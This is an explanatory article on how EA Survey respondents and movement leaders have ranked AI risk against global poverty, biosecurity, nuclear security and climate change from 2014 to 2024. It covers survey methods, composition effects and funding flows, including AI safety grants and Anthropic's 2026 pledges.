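# How effective altruists rank AI risk against biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change

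## What the EA Survey asks and what its numbers can show

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members donate, choose careers and found organisations on that basis, so they first have to decide which problems to prioritise. They call these broad problems cause areas, which include global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, nuclear security, biosecurity (chiefly preventing natural or engineered pandemics) and the risk from advanced AI.

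Several of these causes interest EAs because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Concern about existential risk often goes with longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in deciding how to do good. But someone who isn't a longtermist may still want to prevent an AI catastrophe they expect within ten years, for the sake of people already alive. In the 2022 EA Survey, 46% of respondents agreed with a strong statement of longtermism and 37% disagreed (Elsey and Moss 2024, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*).

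To compare causes, EAs usually look at scale (how much good it would do to solve the problem), neglectedness (how little money and work the problem already receives relative to its size) and tractability (how much progress extra work buys). Put into numbers, the factors multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

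The first term is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. A million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends ten million a year and a 0.001% increase for one that spends a hundred billion. A very large problem can therefore score low on the test if governments and other donors already spend heavily on it.

### Who runs the survey and who answers it

A volunteer group called .impact and a charity called Charity Science ran the first EA Survey in May 2014. .impact repeated it in November 2015, then renamed itself Rethink Charity. Its research offshoot, Rethink Priorities, now runs the survey. The main survey ran in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, with a smaller supplement over the winter of 2023–24, although the entry *Effective Altruism Survey* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes it as annual. Rethink Priorities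 had to look for outside money for the 2024 edition, according to its funding appeal, *2024 version of the EA Survey*.

There is no way to draw a random sample of effective altruists, as Hurford, Reese and colleagues pointed out in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. The organisers instead share a link to the survey where they expect to find effective altruists. They have used newsletters, forum posts, Facebook groups and personal emails, and anyone who receives the link can pass it on. The analysis includes only people who accept the label "effective altruist", however loosely. In 2018 the analysts excluded 315 people who did not.

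The channels matter because respondents from different channels favoured different causes, as McGeoch and Hurford (2017) found in *EA Survey 2017 Series*. They got surprisingly few responses from the official EA newsletter, even though it gave a whole issue to the survey. In 2018 the newsletter was by far the biggest source. Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, traced 1,228 of 3,537 responses to it. LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have long been interested in AI, was the largest referrer in 2014 but brought in 22 people in 2018. Its readers may have come by other links too, but the drop in referrals would, if anything, have lowered AI's ratings.

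More engaged people are also more likely to see the survey link and respond. The survey sorts respondents into five levels of engagement, and the top two, "considerable" and "high", count as highly engaged. These people might, for example, go to EA conferences, lead a local group or work at an EA organisation. A companion report in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* series estimated what share of them take the survey by comparing respondent numbers with known memberships. The survey had 613 respondents who said they were EA Forum members, compared with 1,522 active accounts, and 907 who said they were local group members, compared with about 2,124 regular attendees. Both ratios are roughly 40%, and the report assumed a lower rate for less engaged people.

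By those estimates, the movement had about 6,500 active members, of whom some 2,315, or 36%, were highly engaged. About 55% of respondents to the 2022 survey were highly engaged. Highly engaged members rate AI higher and climate change lower than others do, so their overrepresentation raises the published average for AI and lowers the one for climate change. This may matter little to anyone who wants to know what the people staffing EA organisations think. But the averages don't accurately represent everyone who sympathises with EA, and there is no reliable census to correct them with.

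### One question and three statistics

Respondents rate how much EAs should prioritise each cause in a list. The five possible answers are no resources (1), some resources (2), significant resources (3), near-top priority (4) and top priority (5).

Analysts report the results in three ways. The mean rating is the average score from 1 to 5. The top-priority share is the percentage of respondents who give a cause a 5, and the top or near-top share is the percentage who give it a 4 or a 5. Suppose that 100 people rate two invented causes:

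| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate it 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Rate it 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Rate it 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Rate it 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Rate it 1 | 15 | 0 |
| **Top-priority share** | **30%** | **10%** |
| **Top or near-top share** | **40%** | **60%** |
| **Mean rating** | **3.15** | **3.60** |

Cause A has three times as many top ratings as cause B but scores lower on the other two measures, because 40 people think it deserves little or nothing. The order of real causes can also depend on the measure. *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that animal welfare received more top ratings than biosecurity in 2024 but had a lower mean rating. Biosecurity tends to resemble cause B, with many 4s and few 5s, so anyone who reads only the top-priority shares will underestimate its support.

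The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the step from "no resources" to "some resources" as equal to the step from "near-top" to "top", and respondents may not think of the scale that way. Elsey and Moss therefore add a measure that uses only the order of the answers. For each respondent, they score a pair of causes 1 if the first got the higher rating, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it got the lower one, then average the scores across all respondents. A result of 0.5 means that the two causes are level, and 0.67 means that the first is ahead by roughly two to one. This measure can't be calculated from the table above, because it depends on how the same person rated both causes.

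Another problem is that some respondents chose more than one top priority, and reports calculated the top-priority share from different totals. The 2018 and 2019 surveys asked respondents to give the top rating to only one cause, but Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* report on causes counts 403 people (16%) who chose several. McCormick reported the 2017 top ratings as a percentage of respondents, whereas the cause report in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* series reported them as a percentage of all top ratings.

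In 2019 it made little difference whether a cause's share was calculated from the number of top ratings or the number of people rating. That year 2,033 people rated at least one cause, 1,687 of them gave at least one top rating, and 278 of those gave more than one. That makes at least 1,965 top ratings, close to the number of people rating, because the extra ratings from people who gave several roughly offset the people who gave none. This was a coincidence. In 2024 the top-priority shares of just four causes add up to 101% of respondents, so every cause's share would shrink if it were calculated from the number of top ratings, as in 2019.

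### Comparing one year with another

The list of causes has changed too, and the changes fall heavily on the ones that compete with AI.

| Survey | Form of answer | AI risk | Biosecurity and nuclear security | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Support it: yes or no | Own option | No option of their own | "Environmentalism" |
| 2015, 2017 | Five-point scale | Own option | No option of their own | "Environmentalism" |
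| 2018 onwards | Five-point scale | Own option | Separate options | "Climate change" |

AI has a continuous series of ratings from 2015, but biosecurity and nuclear security were not rated separately until 2018. Before then, respondents who worried about pandemics could express that only through a catch-all option for existential or far-future concerns other than AI. The climate option changed from "environmentalism" in 2017 to "climate change" in 2018. Environmentalism also includes conservation and pollution, so a change in ratings between those years could come from the new label alone. The 2014 figures can show which causes had the most supporters, but they cannot be compared with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

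Dividing one broad option into several also splits the vote. A respondent who would have given the broad option a single 5 has to choose among its parts, at least if they follow the request to pick one. This affects top-priority shares more than mean ratings, because each cause gets its own rating.

In 2019, Rethink Priorities tested how much it matters how causes are grouped by adding a question that made respondents pick a single broad cause: global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work (which supports the movement itself), the long-term future together with catastrophic and existential risk, or something else. Global poverty had the most top ratings on the detailed list, but the long-term future came first when people could choose only one broad cause. It was the choice of 85% of those who had rated AI a top priority, but only 55% of those who had rated biosecurity a top priority and 46%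 of those who had rated climate change one. Whether "most EAs" favour one group of causes therefore depends a good deal on how the causes are grouped.

Even with an unchanged question, an average can move because different people answer it. This is a composition effect, and a small invented case shows how strong it can be. Say 1,000 people take the survey. The 400 highly engaged among them rate AI at 4.2 on average, and the other 600 rate it at 3.2. The mean is

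(400 × 4.2 + 600 × 3.2) / 1,000 = 3.60

Two years later, 300 of the less engaged have drifted away and do not answer. They were typical of their group, nobody new arrives, and everyone who stays gives exactly the rating they gave before. The mean is now

(400 × 4.2 + 300 × 3.2) / 700 = 3.77

In this example, AI's mean rating rises by 0.17 points because some people left, even though nobody changed their mind. With about 1,800 people rating a cause and a typical spread of one point, random error on a mean is only about 0.05 points either way. The charts' error bars cover this random error but not the effect of who left. Departures on this scale are plausible, since about 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 and about 1,850 did in 2024, but these totals don't show which sort of person dropped out.

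Looking at the highly engaged and the rest separately helps guard against this. In the invented case, the two groups' averages would stay at 4.2 and 3.2, showing that the overall average changed only because the mix of respondents did. Rethink Priorities has asked about engagement since 2019, so the check is possible from then on. It is imperfect because AI's average can also rise within the highly engaged group if members who care most about poverty leave and similar people don't replace them.

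According to the 2019 report, the survey cannot distinguish changed minds from changed recruitment without a panel, meaning the same people answering year after year. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, assembled a partial panel by using scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 had moved AI up into their top or near-top causes and seven had moved it out, a ratio of about five to one in AI's favour. But the matched group is under a tenth of the 2,352 EA respondents to .impact's 2015 survey, and it leaves out people who lost interest in EA before the second survey, possibly because of its turn towards AI. The 2019 survey instead asked respondents whether their main cause had changed since they joined, and 42% said that it had. That figure relies on their memories and also leaves out everyone who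 had quit.

### Priority and probability

The survey asks what EAs should prioritise, so these figures don't measure how probable or dangerous they think each catastrophe is. A respondent could consistently believe that nuclear war is more likely this century than an AI catastrophe and still rate AI 5 and nuclear security 3, perhaps because they think civilisation would recover from the war or that a small movement can do little about state arsenals. Another may regard serious climate damage as close to certain but rate climate change 2 because so much money already goes to it. A fall in the rating for nuclear security alone is therefore not evidence that EAs have come to think nuclear war less likely.

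The ratings also don't show how someone who gives both AI and biosecurity a 5 would divide a million dollars between them. Rethink Priorities has more recently asked for percentage allocations, but in categories too broad to compare AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. The 2023–24 supplement, which about 600 people answered, compared AI with all other existential risks combined, and the 2024 survey grouped AI with those other risks under a single "longtermist" heading. The five-point ratings are therefore the figures to use for comparing the four causes.

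## 2014 to 2023: global poverty leads while AI rises

Global poverty was the most popular single cause in every EA Survey from 2014 to 2020. By the end of 2022, AI was almost level with it. The published measures changed, so the figures below don't form one continuous series. The AI figures for 2018 and 2019 are ranges because the reports give a single range for several causes.

| Survey | People | Measure | Poverty | AI risk |
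|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Support the cause | 71% | 41% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | Top priority | 37% | 9.4% at most |
| 2017 | About 1,470 | Top priority | 41% | 16% |
| 2018 | 2,455 | Top or near-top priority | 65% | 31–48% |
| 2019 | 2,033 | Top or near-top priority | 62% | 44–49% |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Ratings compared in pairs | Roughly level | Roughly level |

In 2014, respondents could support as many causes as they liked. Hurford and colleagues counted 579 supporters of poverty work, 332 of AI work, 317 of environmentalism and 301 of work on other existential risks. AI's total may be somewhat inflated because many respondents came through LessWrong that year.

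In .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% of respondents made poverty their top priority. Research into which causes to prioritise came second with 9.4%, so AI's share can't have been higher.

In 2017, 601 respondents gave poverty the top rating and 237 gave it to AI. The share who wanted AI to receive no resources had fallen from about 16% in the early surveys to about 6%. The 16% presumably comes from 2015, since the 2014 form had no such answer. Support for AI was strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 62.7% rated it top or near-top, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But only 3.7% of respondents lived there, so the Bay Area raised the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

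### One poverty option against several existential risks

Vote splitting favoured poverty in the count of top ratings, because poverty was a single option while existential risk had several. From 2018 these were AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and "other" existential risks. If 40 people out of 100 put poverty first and the other 60 split evenly over those four options, poverty wins with 40 votes to 15 for each of the others, even though most people chose an existential risk.

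Vote splitting doesn't explain poverty's lead in 2017. AI received 237 top ratings and other far-future concerns received 150, so at most 387 people gave a top rating to either, well short of poverty's 601. The true number is probably lower, since anyone who gave both a top rating is counted twice. This overlap was large in 2014, when the options for AI, other existential risks and the far future had 866 supporters in total, but only 441 after removing duplicates.

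For 2018, Rethink Priorities combined the four existential risks, counting each respondent once. The combined group came much closer to global poverty but still ranked below it. Nuclear security added little to the group. Only 22% of respondents rated nuclear security top or near-top, level with mental health at the bottom of the list, and its mean rating was below 3.

The order finally changed with the forced-choice question of 2019, when people had to pick one broad cause. According to the cause report in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 40.8% of the 2,024 people who answered chose the long-term future, more than chose poverty. On the detailed list, the four existential risks combined had still come second. Supporters of each cause went to the long-term future in very different proportions:

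| Gave a top rating to | Then chose the long-term future |
|---|---|
| AI risk | 85% |
| Other existential risks | 77% |
| Nuclear security | 60% |
| Biosecurity | 55% |
| Climate change | 46% |

Adding up the detailed options therefore wrongly includes the 45% of biosecurity's strongest supporters who preferred some other broad cause, and leaves out the many climate supporters who saw their cause as part of the long-term future. It also leaves out more than 300 people who gave no cause a top rating but still had to choose a broad one. Poverty's supporters were much more consistent, with 87% of them picking poverty again.

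Climate change also narrowly overtook AI in top ratings in 2019, after trailing it in 2018. AI stayed ahead on the mean rating, so the change was among people with strong feelings about one cause or the other. According to the demographics report in the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, half of the 2019 respondents had been involved in EA for at least three years, compared with one year in 2018. Longer-standing members had tended to favour AI, so this change in the sample should have raised AI's ratings relative to those of climate change.

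Men and women also differed in how often they put AI or climate change first. In 2018, 22.6% of men chose AI as their top priority and 7.9% chose climate change, compared with 9.3% and 15.7% of women. About two-thirds of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, AI would still have led climate change, but by about 16% to 12% instead of roughly 18% to 10%.

### People who changed cause and people who left

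AI could have risen in the rankings because EAs changed their minds or because different people joined and left. The panel that Hurford and Barnett matched across 2015 and 2017 is direct evidence that many changed their minds. Far more people in it moved towards AI than away from it. Other far-future causes had a net gain of 14 people who rated them top or near-top, and poverty had a net loss of eight. Poverty's net loss was larger when counting only top ratings, as 35 people stopped calling it the top priority and only 11 started to.

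Comparing long-standing and newer members is less informative. In 2017, about half of those who had joined by 2013 gave AI a top or near-top rating, and later arrivals were less likely to do so. People may come to favour AI as they spend time in EA, but the same gap would appear if early members who cared about poverty had left. Newcomers also varied from year to year, giving poverty lower priority than veterans did in the 2015 survey and higher priority in the 2017 survey.

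In 2019, 42% of respondents said their main cause had changed, and 784 of them named their old one. Of these 784, 57% had started with poverty and 11% with climate change. AI was the most common new top priority among those who had moved away from poverty, although most chose other causes. Just over half of everyone who had changed cause picked the long-term future in the forced-choice question.

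Of the 826 people who chose the long-term future, 55% were converts from a different main cause, compared with 16% of those who chose poverty. Some converts may only have moved from one existential risk to another, but so many had started from poverty that this can't explain most of the change.

None of this shows how many people left because they disagreed. Among 2019 respondents whose interest in EA had fallen over the previous year, differing views on causes were the second most common reason, but these people were still interested enough to fill in the survey. The choice of causes also seems to affect who joins. Elsey and Moss report that 31.5% of respondents asked in the winter of 2023–24 thought they probably would not have got involved if EA had not done much on the causes they cared about at the time. Many people changed their minds about causes, and changes in membership probably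 mattered too, but nobody has measured the effect of membership well enough to compare the two.

### The pandemic and the near-tie

COVID-19 made little difference to biosecurity's share of top ratings, which rose from 4% in 2018 and 2019 to 6% in 2020. Poverty still clearly had the highest mean rating that year. AI came next, level with research into which causes to prioritise, followed by biosecurity and climate change, which were close together. Nuclear security remained near the bottom.

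The next survey ran in November and December 2022, and about 3,000 people rated each cause. Poverty, AI and biosecurity were now rated clearly above the rest. Half of respondents called biosecurity a near-top priority, but it got far fewer top-priority ratings than poverty or AI. Climate change had a fairly low average rating but a relatively large number of top ratings.

Elsey and Moss's pairwise measure, which scores a tie as half a win, is called the probability of superiority. For biosecurity against climate change it was about 0.67. That could happen, for example, if 50 people out of 100 rated biosecurity higher, 34 rated the two equally and 16 rated climate higher:

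(50 + 34 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.67

Biosecurity beat nuclear security by about the same margin. Comparisons among poverty, AI and biosecurity all came out close to 0.5.

Despite this near-tie, more and less engaged respondents differed greatly. Highly engaged respondents gave AI their highest average rating, placed both AI and biosecurity above poverty, and rated climate change especially low. Less engaged respondents rated climate change above most other causes, with poverty the main exception. Of the highly engaged, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones. For the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%. Elsey and Moss counted five options as longtermist and three as near-term, which made a longtermist favourite more likely, but that applies to both groups and can't explain the difference between them.

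Support for biosecurity also depended less on philosophy than support for AI did. People who agreed with longtermism, or were willing to back projects with a low chance of a very large success, tended to rate AI higher and poverty and climate lower. These beliefs were much less related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. This may be why biosecurity gets so many near-top ratings, since even someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to fear a pandemic.

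The share of respondents who were highly engaged grew from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, which would have raised AI's average rating by itself. This effect was probably small, because even if highly engaged people rated AI one point above everyone else, an increase of 11 percentage points in their share would add only 0.11 to the mean. Ratings of AI, biosecurity and nuclear security also rose over those years among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

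### When did concern about pandemics and nuclear war peak?

The reports on the 2022 and 2024 surveys give conflicting accounts of the trend after 2020. Elsey and Moss describe large rises for biosecurity and nuclear security between 2020 and 2022, and suggest that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine may have caused them. Pedersen and Moss write that most causes peaked in 2020, and that nuclear security declined from then until 2024. They also name the pandemic and the war as likely causes of the peak.

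The earlier account is more plausible. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after the 2020 survey but well before the next one. Pedersen and Moss also link the later decline to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of EA's largest donors. They date the loss of funds from 2021, though FTX collapsed in November 2022. Both explanations make more sense if the high point came in the 2022 survey, and the 2024 report may have placed it one survey too early. Pedersen and Moss also say biosecurity has declined "since the last EA Survey", which fits a high reading in 2022.

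For nuclear security and biosecurity, then, 2022 is the better date for the peak. The rating for climate change, however, could well have risen by 2020 and fallen back, since Elsey and Moss found it close to its 2018 level in 2022.

### How respondents and leaders would divide the resources

Respondents to the supplementary survey of winter 2023–24 gave an average of 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to existential risks other than AI, 5.1% to wild animals, and 7.3% to other causes. AI received more than all other existential risks combined, including pandemics and nuclear war.

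In the summer of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA conferences, sent a similar question to 56 people invited to its annual Leaders Forum, and 33 replied. Most were staff of EA organisations.

| | Respondents, winter 2023–24 | Leaders, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, other existential risks and other long-term work | 39.2% | 54.3% |
| Global health and animal welfare | 53.5% | 23.5% |
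| Building the movement and comparing causes | Not an option | 20.3% |
| Other | 7.3% | About 2% |

The leaders had an extra option, to which they gave a fifth of their budget. Counting only the first two rows, long-term causes get 42% from the respondents and 70% from the leaders. The surveys were more than four years apart, but a change of opinion over that time is unlikely to explain the gap, since AI's ratings had been rising among ordinary respondents.

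Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues*, reports that attendees of a similar event in 2020 wanted 28% of resources to go to AI, 9% to biosecurity and 9% to global poverty. They differed most from ordinary respondents on poverty, to which the latter allocated more than three times as much.

The guest list partly explains this. In a comment under *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, someone from the organisers' side accepted that the 2019 event "did skew longtermist" and that its attendees did not represent the whole movement. But in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020), Ben Todd of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that they did represent its most committed members. Among the roughly 450 people who reported the highest level of engagement in the 2019 EA Survey, 48% of top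 causes were longtermist and 24% near-term, close to the leaders' split. Among the moderately engaged, the favourites were poverty with 29.8% and climate change with 19.5%. Todd acknowledges that a favourite cause is not the same as a share of a budget, so the match is only approximate.

A commenter objected that the match might result from people leaving. Someone who cares about poverty and finds EA increasingly devoted to the long-term future may stop going to its events and describe themselves as less engaged, even if they give as much to charity as before. The highly engaged group would then agree with the leaders partly because those who disagreed had left it. In reply, David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed to EA Forum members, because being a member depends less directly on working for an EA organisation or attending EA conferences. Their priorities had moved only slightly towards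 the long-term future between 2017 and 2019. That makes it less likely that many people who favoured other causes left in those two years, but many could have left before 2017.

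## 2024 to 2026: AI draws level while nuclear and climate fall

The 2024 EA Survey opened on 9 December. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely", to take part, and about 1,850 people rated the causes. Rethink Priorities has published no newer survey, so the most recent ratings are two years old.

AI risk shared first place with global poverty, which the survey listed as "global health and poverty". Both had mean ratings just below 4.

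| Cause | Top | Near-top | Top or near-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 40% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 34% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

Random error would seldom produce a five-point gap in top ratings with this many respondents, so AI probably did have more enthusiasts than poverty. AI presumably had more low ratings too, because the two causes had about the same mean rating.

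Respondents were split on climate change, with 35% rating it top or near-top, 27% choosing "significant resources", and 38% wanting it to get only some resources or none. Climate change and mental health had the two lowest mean ratings.

Nuclear security ranked above those two and below the four leading causes. Mental health had the fewest top and near-top ratings of any cause, so at least 5% of respondents must have rated nuclear security a top priority and at least 14% a near-top one. At least half thought it deserved significant resources or more.

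### What changed after 2022

AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024. Biosecurity slipped, although the 47% who called it near-top were close to the half who had done so in 2022. Climate change and nuclear security fell to their lowest levels, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

Climate change, which had rated well above nuclear security in 2020, was now behind it.

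The war in Ukraine may have raised concern about nuclear weapons in 2022, but the fighting was still going on in December 2024, so the end of the war can't explain the later drop. Respondents may have got used to the danger, or other causes may have come to seem more urgent.

### Engagement and ideas

Engagement predicted ratings better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or years in the movement did. Highly engaged respondents rated AI, animal welfare and movement building higher than less engaged respondents did, and poverty and climate change lower. The two groups differed little on biosecurity and nuclear security. Women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and poverty higher than men did, but Ballan describes these differences as small compared with those between engagement levels.

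As in 2022, respondents who agreed with longtermism or accepted long odds tended to rate AI higher and poverty and climate change lower, while ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little to do with such views. In 2024 the pattern also held for people who were willing to be risk-neutral even if that made them more likely to achieve nothing, and for people who thought that most of the future's value will come from the experiences of digital minds. Those who thought EAs should defer to mainstream experts on most topics tended to rate AI lower.

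Agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024, so the spread of longtermism probably doesn't explain why AI gained support. Some respondents may instead have come to expect dangerous AI sooner.

### How respondents and leaders would split the resources

The 2024 survey also asked what percentage of EA's resources should go to each of a few broad categories. Earlier that year, Rethink Priorities had asked a similar question of 25 attendees at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund the movement's central organisations.

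| | All respondents | Highly engaged | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, including global catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| Near-term, for humans | 36.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Near-term, for animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | 23.8% |

Respondents also gave an average of 10.0% to "other" causes, which brings the sum of the averages to 105.9%. The sum exceeds 100% because the analysts calculated each average only from the people who filled in that box. Someone with no other causes in mind could leave "other" blank instead of entering a zero, and the blank would not lower the average. If all the excess came from that box, the true figure for "other" would be about 4%.

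People who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as people who rated AI low. The category also covered global catastrophic risks, so people could give to it without being longtermists.

The same averages help to show whether AI's rise was a composition effect. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to longtermist causes. If *h* is the share of respondents who were highly engaged, then

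38.9*h* + 29.7(1 − *h*) = 35.0

which gives *h* = 0.58. Repeating the sum for near-term human causes, to which less engaged respondents gave 45.8%, gives 0.57. So a little under 60% of the 2024 respondents were highly engaged, compared with 55% in 2022. With a one-point gap between the two groups' ratings of AI, a change that small would add only about 0.03 to AI's mean, though departures within each group could have added more.

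When asked a more detailed question, the leaders gave AI 26.8% of resources, global health 15.7%, farm animal welfare 14.7%, community building 10.2% and biosecurity 8.2%. Most other causes got between 3% and 5%. The leaders disagreed widely, with answers for AI ranging from about 5% to 45%.

AI's share had hardly changed since the 2019 leaders' survey. Global health had risen from 10.9% to 16.2% on the comparable figures, and farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%, while the shares of most other causes had fallen. Some of this may reflect who was invited. The organisers chose the 2024 attendees with EA's branding and funding in mind, and the 2019 event had leaned towards longtermists. With 25 people, inviting a few different ones could change an average by several points.

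These leaders leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement with doing so more than a point lower than the previous year's attendees did. They agreed most strongly that AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA.

80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation, moved in the other direction in March 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to advanced AI, while keeping its existing material on other problems online. Many people first learn about EA through 80,000 Hours, so the change could raise AI's ratings in the next survey even if no existing member changes their mind.

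### Where the money went

Grants are a useful check on these opinions because they involve real trade-offs. But a few donors supply most of the money, and they may not share the survey respondents' views. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

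Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, put total funding across EA-aligned funders at about $1.2 billion in 2024. Open Philanthropy accounted for $600–700 million of that, and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, for $200–230 million.

Trends by cause are harder to establish. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco added up grants by year and at first concluded that EA funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. Readers then found two large gaps in the 2025 figures. Jacco had estimated GiveWell's grants by doubling the first-half total, which gave a figure about $155 million below the $350 million GiveWell expected to grant. Open Philanthropy's public database also seemed to be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding more sources,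 Jacco withdrew the claim of an overall decline.

The grant figures for 2022 to 2024 are more complete. In Jacco's original series, longtermist grants fell by 13% over those two years and animal welfare grants by 23%, even though AI and animal welfare were gaining support among survey respondents. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the most likely reason for the drop, since losing one very rich donor can cut a cause's funding however popular the cause is.

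Jacco also broke down Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks and found that more money was going to AI than in the previous five years or so, while spending on the other areas had stayed roughly steady. By that account, AI's growth did not come at the expense of pandemic work. A commenter found this hard to reconcile with cutbacks at organisations that study other catastrophes, saying that ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war, had cut back heavily and that two research centres on global catastrophic risk had shrunk. Jacco replied that the breakdown covered only one funder.

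Both could be right if the smaller funders that used to support such work have turned to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, seems to have done so. It expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Sorting the 89 recommended organisations by the work on their websites gives this approximate split:

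| Cause | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

Nuclear war falls under "other catastrophic risks", which had a larger place in the fund's earlier rounds. The split is much more lopsided than the survey ratings, in which 62% of respondents put biosecurity at or near the top and about 70% put AI there. But the split reflects one donor's process, and ratings don't translate directly into budget shares.

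Spending on nuclear security and climate change is hard to track in any of these records. For Open Philanthropy, Jacco's main series counts only AI, pandemics and related science as longtermist spending, so neither cause has its own line. The original version also left out Founders Pledge, which runs a climate fund. These omissions don't mean that spending was zero.

### The growth of AI safety funding

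Money for AI safety has grown quickly since the last survey. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors on the EA Forum, lists these estimates from the summer of 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
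| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others | $29 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1.78 billion** |

The second column is a forecast. The figure for Longview, which advises large donors, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the summer, and its programme includes biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is its whole 2025 round, including grants to other causes. Some money may appear twice, where one funder gave to another.

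Even so, AI safety funding is clearly rising. In Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines public grant records with estimates, AI safety funding since 2003 totaled $2.8 billion. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, that year alone will bring in well over half that total. Trace is better for totals than for fine comparisons between causes, because Manifund labels grants mostly with AI and warns that the labels may be wrong.

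Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million for AI in 2025 was about 40% of the roughly $1 billion it gave that year. Leaders surveyed in 2024 wanted an average of 26.8% of EA resources to go to AI, so the largest funder was already well above that level. The true share may be higher because the estimate includes only public grants, or lower because it includes a general fund for catastrophic risks that may support other work.

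Coefficient Giving still funds global health, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. It has also promised to donate any equity it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that provides mosquito nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains. It wants to avoid a financial stake in companies affected by its policy work. The gift will produce no cash for some time, and nobody knows what it will be worth.

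### What Anthropic's flotation may add

Far larger sums may come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the promised giving. At the offer price of $83 a share, the amounts are roughly these:

| Source | Value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has put in the shares but set no timetable for grants |
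| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |

The first three come to about $136 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion. The founders' promise is the least secure. Anthropic's filing for the flotation describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients.

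Much less money has been committed to projects, and little of it concerns existential risk. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local groups. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help the organizations use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, not charity.

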